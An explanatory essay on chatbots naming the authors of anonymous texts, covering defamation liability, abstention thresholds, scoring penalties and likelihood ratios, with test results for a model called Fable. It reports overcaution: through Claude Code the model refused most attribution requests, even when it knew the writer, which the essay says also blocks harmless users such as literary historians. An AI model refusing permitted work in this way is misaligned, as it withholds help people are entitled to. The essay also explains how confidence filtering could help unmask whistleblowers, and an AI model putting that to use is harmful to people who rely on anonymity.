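A user who passes on a wrong name is usually easier to sue than the company. In American and English law, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally liable as if they had made it first, and saying "according to ChatGPT" is no defence. Hatfill, for instance, sued the magazines' publishers as well as Foster. The plaintiff also faces fewer difficulties when a user publishes the name, because the post is public, its wording is fixed, and a known person decided to publish it. According to an analysis of the Georgia judgment from the think tank AEI, Walters would have had a stronger case against a newspaper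 that printed the accusation.

The warnings that protect the company also weaken the user's legal defense. AEI quotes OpenAI's terms, under which users must check output for accuracy and should not rely on it as their only source of truth. A journalist who ignored those terms and published a private person's name would struggle to show reasonable care. The user's position is even weaker if the chatbot answered "probably X, 30%" and the user posted "X wrote this". The user has then turned a guess into a statement of fact, and the company can fairly say that its system never made that statement.

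In the United States, Section 230 also protects people who repost online what somebody else has written, so it might protect users who repost a chatbot's answer. If an AI company counts as the author of its chatbot's output, a user who posts an answer unchanged could claim to be passing on someone else's content. A plaintiff would reply that the user helped create the answer by asking for it, and courts have yet to settle the point. The defence would not cover a printed newspaper or a user who added an accusation of their own.

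An employer who shares the name only with a few managers has more protection, because defamation law gives some protection to people who speak in good faith to others with a legitimate interest in the subject. They lose it if they know the claim is false or, in many American states, are reckless about whether it is true. In Europe, an employer who records the name also becomes responsible under the GDPR for its accuracy. Someone who asks a chatbot purely out of private curiosity is exempt from the GDPR, but the exemption generally ends if they post the answer publicly.

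## What makes wrong names rarer?

The way an employer asks a chatbot who wrote a text affects how many wrong names it gives, and so how many the employer can repeat. In a follow-up test on 500 public reviews and 500 Reddit comments, Desai and colleagues used two prompts to ask Fable 5.2 who wrote each text. One was a plain question, such as "Who wrote this text?" The other was the longer prompt from their main tests, which asks for a list of clues and a best answer even when the model is unsure. They sent each prompt through Anthropic's programming interface (API) and through Claude Code, with Claude Code's tools switched off and its usual instructions replaced.

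| Texts | Question | Route | Right names | Wrong names | No name | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Longer | API | 134 | 308 | 58 | 30% |
| Reviews | Plain | API | 128 | 166 | 206 | 44% |
| Reviews | Longer | Claude Code | 97 | 87 | 316 | 53% |
| Reviews | Plain | Claude Code | 47 | 17 | 436 | 73% |
| Reddit | Longer | API | 181 | 299 | 20 | 38% |
| Reddit | Plain | API | 157 | 139 | 204 | 53% |
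| Reddit | Longer | Claude Code | 145 | 146 | 209 | 50% |
| Reddit | Plain | Claude Code | 22 | 12 | 466 | 65% |

Through the API, the plain question about reviews produced 294 names, of which 128 were right. The longer prompt produced 442 names, of which 134 were right, so it added 148 names but only six more right ones. On Reddit, it added 184 names and 24 more right ones. The longer prompt also changed the form of the answer, so the request to guess may not explain the whole difference.

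Claude Code cut the number of wrong names much further, but it also lost more of the right ones. With the plain question about reviews, it gave 64 names, of which 47 were right. That was 90% fewer wrong names and 63% fewer right ones than the API gave. On Reddit, it gave 91% fewer wrong names and 86% fewer right ones, so the reduction was hardly selective.

The two routes differed in why Fable gave no name. Through the API, most replies without a name were statements that it couldn't identify the writer, mainly for people it had little knowledge of. Through Claude Code, many replies were refusals, even when it had good knowledge of the writer. Desai and colleagues don't explain why the route matters so much.

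Of the 1,244 refusals across all eight runs, 1,035 (83%) mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person. Far fewer mentioned anonymity or privacy. The stated reason fits the Reddit results badly, because a model trying to avoid naming the wrong person should first withhold the names it doubts.

These results come from only one model, and from samples that favour writers it knows.

The wording that lets a model abstain can also matter more than the level of certainty the prompt requires. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, put factual questions to 12 versions of four small open models and told them to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right. On average they abstained on 20% of the questions. An extra line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required certainty from 50% to 90% changed the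 rate by less than one percentage point. The models could answer 35% to 61% of the questions correctly when they had to answer, so when they abstained on 91%, they must have withheld many correct answers.

### How sure is sure enough?

The right threshold for giving a name depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let W be the cost of a wrong name, M the cost of withholding a right one, and p the probability that the name is right. Giving the name has an average cost of (1 − p) × W, and withholding it has an average cost of p × M. Giving it is therefore better when:

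p > W ÷ (W + M)

A historian studying an unsigned Victorian review might consider naming the wrong author as bad as failing to name the right one, and so name anyone who is more than 50% likely to have written it. An employer looking for the author of a threatening letter might consider it 19 times as bad to dismiss an innocent person as to miss the guilty one. The threshold for dismissal is then 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. Suppose a chatbot names a suspect and is 80% likely to be right. Over 100 such cases, acting on the name would produce 20 wrong dismissals, which the employer considers as bad as missing 380 guilty people, while doing nothing would miss 80.

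A missed name harms the employer, but a wrong one mostly harms an innocent employee, so employers who consider only the harm to themselves will set the threshold too low. Developers have a different problem, because the same chatbot serves the historian and the employer, and no single threshold suits both.

The formula also needs a probability that matches the system's record on similar texts. Fable's stated confidence is too low, so a 95% cut-off on it would discard many names that are very probably right. The threshold applies to each name separately. Fable's answers with at least 25% confidence were right 87% of the time, but those close to 25% were presumably right less often.

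Even so, filtering guesses by stated confidence seems to work better than letting the model decide when to abstain. The 87% is higher than the precision in any row of the table above, although that experiment included more writers Fable knew, which should have helped it. The filter removes about a fifth of the right names. It protects people only if the developer hides the rejected guesses, because a user who sees "X, 8%" has still seen X's name.

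A filter that works on one set of questions may fail on another. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to judge whether a model's answers to factual questions were right, and showed only the answers that passed a threshold. Compared with a filter based on the model's own judgment, this raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the trained component still beat the simpler filter, but both scored worse than answering nothing. Moon also found that a threshold calibrated on one set of questions could do worse on another than the simple "I abstain" line.

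Training the model to abstain has had mixed results. Terven and colleagues tried several versions of reinforcement learning and found no consistent gain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for teaching models to follow the level of certainty a user requests, and notes that an earlier method did not produce different behaviour at different levels. None of these experiments involved naming authors.

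### Scores that reward abstention

Developers are more likely to build models that abstain well if their tests penalise wrong answers more than missing ones. Terven and colleagues use a rule with a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining scores zero. The expected score for answering is:

p × (1 − t) − (1 − p) × t = p − t

Answering therefore improves the expected score only when p is greater than t. An equivalent rule gives one point for a right answer and subtracts L points for a wrong one, which makes the threshold L ÷ (1 + L). A one-point penalty sets the threshold at 50%, and a three-point penalty sets it at 75%.

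Applying this second rule to the 500 reviews shows how much the penalty matters:

| Question and route | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, API | 134 | −174 | −790 |
| Plain, API | 128 | −38 | −370 |
| Longer, Claude Code | 97 | 10 | −164 |
| Plain, Claude Code | 47 | 30 | −4 |
| Never naming anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong names, the version that guesses most scores highest. A one-point penalty reverses the order of the four versions, and with a three-point penalty it would be best to name nobody. Abstaining can also lower the score. On Reddit, with a one-point penalty, the plain question scores 18 through the API and 10 through Claude Code, because Claude Code withheld so many right names.

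Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they disagreed, the model abstained. This safeguard reduced the number of wrong answers from every model, but also the number of right ones, so it lowered their scores on ordinary accuracy, which doesn't penalize wrong answers. It also takes three requests instead of one, and it can't catch a mistake that the model repeats, as Fable did with some Reddit users.

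Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess freely when the penalty is small and abstain when it is large. The four models abstained more as the stakes rose, though not enough. Moon's much smaller models barely adjusted, so a developer would have to check that a model follows the stated penalty.

### A likelihood ratio in place of a name

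A system could instead report how strongly a text points to one person, and leave the prior to someone who knows the case. Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024) made an early attempt to get such evidence from large language models in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*. They gave a model a sample of one candidate's writing, followed by a line announcing another text by the same author, and added up the log probabilities it assigned to the tokens of the unsigned text. They did this for every candidate and used Bayes' rule to turn the totals into probabilities of authorship.

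In one of their examples, an unsigned film review scores −958.41 after one reviewer's sample and −964.51 after another's. If the scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the difference of 6.10 means the review is e^6.10, or about 446, times as probable after the first sample as after the second. If only these two people could have written it and both were equally likely beforehand, the first reviewer has a 99.8% chance of being the author.

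That figure depends heavily on the prior. Hu and colleagues gave every candidate the same prior and always included the true author, which in effect gave everyone else in the world a prior of zero. Under these conditions, Llama-3-70B chose the right reviewer 85% of the time from ten candidates and 76% of the time from 50. GPT-4-Turbo was right 34% of the time when they simply asked it to choose from ten. They measured how often the right author ranked near the top, but not whether the probabilities were well calibrated. The ratio of 446 also compares only two reviewers, and a third person's writing might fit better than either's.

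Forensic analysts address this last problem by comparing the suspect with a sample of other people, but calibration then takes much more work. Barlow and colleagues point out that comparable texts, such as threatening letters, may be hard to find, and that different ways of pairing texts by different authors can give systematically different ratios.

Deliberate imitation is another risk. Barlow and colleagues cite a man who wrote messages in his wife's name and used semicolons even more often than she did. A method that treats each semicolon as fresh evidence could assign a higher and higher probability to her being the author.

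No one seems to have published a test of whether chatbots can state well-calibrated likelihood ratios for authorship, or whether people given a ratio accuse fewer innocent people than those given a name. Ratios might not reduce false accusations, since people easily misread them.

### Strangers in the test and "none of these" on the list

To find out how often a system names someone when it should abstain, testers have to include texts by people it can't identify. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) does this with AI authors. It includes texts from language models absent from the training examples, counts a method as correct when it rejects those texts, and uses one confidence threshold for all its tests. A similar test for people would use writing by authors with little or nothing online.

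A test to show that confident wrong names are rare would have to be large. If a system gives a confident wrong name for a share r of strangers' texts, the chance that a test with n such texts finds no case is (1 − r)^n. For a rate of one in 1,000 and a test with 3,000 texts, that chance is about 5%. A tester would therefore need about 3,000 strangers' texts without a confident wrong name to be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in 1,000. The tester would also need to know who wrote each text and have permission to use it.

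Another remedy is to show users several candidates, so that they can see how uncertain the answer is. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors, and had the models divide their confidence among the five. Gloire and Mitra then formed a "suspect set" by adding names, starting with the most likely, until their combined confidence reached a threshold. If a model gives the five candidates 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the set for a 50% threshold contains the first two.

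If one person wrote the text, a list of two names includes at least one person who didn't write it. With 50 candidates, Hu and colleagues' method ranked the right author first 76% of the time and in the top five 87%. Showing five names instead of one would include the right author for 11 more texts in every 100, but it would also show at least four wrong names for every text.

The five percentages also add up to 100%, which leaves no chance that someone else wrote the paper. If the list included "none of these" and the model gave that option 50%, the other figures would shrink to 20%, 15%, 7.5%, 5% and 2.5%, and the set for a 50% threshold would contain no names.

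It is hard to predict how often models would choose "none of these". In the multiple-choice tests by Abdallah and colleagues, models chose "none of the above" only 11% of the time when it was right, whereas the models Moon tested chose "I abstain" for almost everything. Desai and colleagues gave Fable a list of conference reviewers and told it that the author had to be on the list. Repeating that test with "none of these" as an option would show how often Fable chooses it, and how many wrong names and right names it prevents.

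### Evidence the model hasn't used

An investigator can also require independent evidence before acting on a name. Suppose a name is 87% likely to be right, or odds of about 6.7 to 1. The investigator then learns when the letter was posted, and that timing is ten times as probable if the named person wrote it as if someone else did. The odds rise to 67 to 1, a probability of 98.5%, which passes the employer's 95% threshold. If the timing were instead ten times as probable for another author, the probability would fall to about 40%.

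This calculation is valid only if the model hasn't already used the evidence in its guess. If the model has read an anonymous review that cites several papers by one researcher, an investigator who notices those citations should not count them again. Checking the facts in the model's explanation adds little for the same reason. A second model's agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because models from different companies tend to have information about the same people.

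Nobody seems to have measured how many false attributions such a rule would prevent. It works only if people follow it, and the Kentucky lawsuit over face recognition alleges that a detective broke a similar one. It also burdens innocent people, since looking for more evidence means investigating someone who may have done nothing.

### More reliable names, less anonymity

Most of these remedies make the remaining names more reliable, which is a serious objection to them. Desai and colleagues warn that whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse may depend on anonymity for their safety. Anyone hunting for such a person can use a confidence filter to pick out the guesses most likely to be right.

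The threshold formula assumes that a correct name is worth having, so it does not cover the danger of identifying someone correctly. If correctly naming a whistleblower leads to retaliation, a correct name does harm just as a wrong one does, and no probability is high enough to justify giving it. Someone has to decide whether the author should be named at all before asking how high the probability must be.

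Refusals avoid the objection because they prevent both right and wrong names. When asked the plain question about 500 Reddit comments, Claude Code gave only 22 right names and 12 wrong ones. But the protection was uneven, since the same model gave 296 names for the same comments through the API. Refusals also affect people with harmless reasons to ask, such as literary historians. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers could make models refuse more often, and they told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing them.

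Developers also can't enforce refusals in models that people can download and modify. Desai and colleagues asked only one such model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to name human authors. It was nearly always wrong, so for now it threatens anonymity much less than Fable does.
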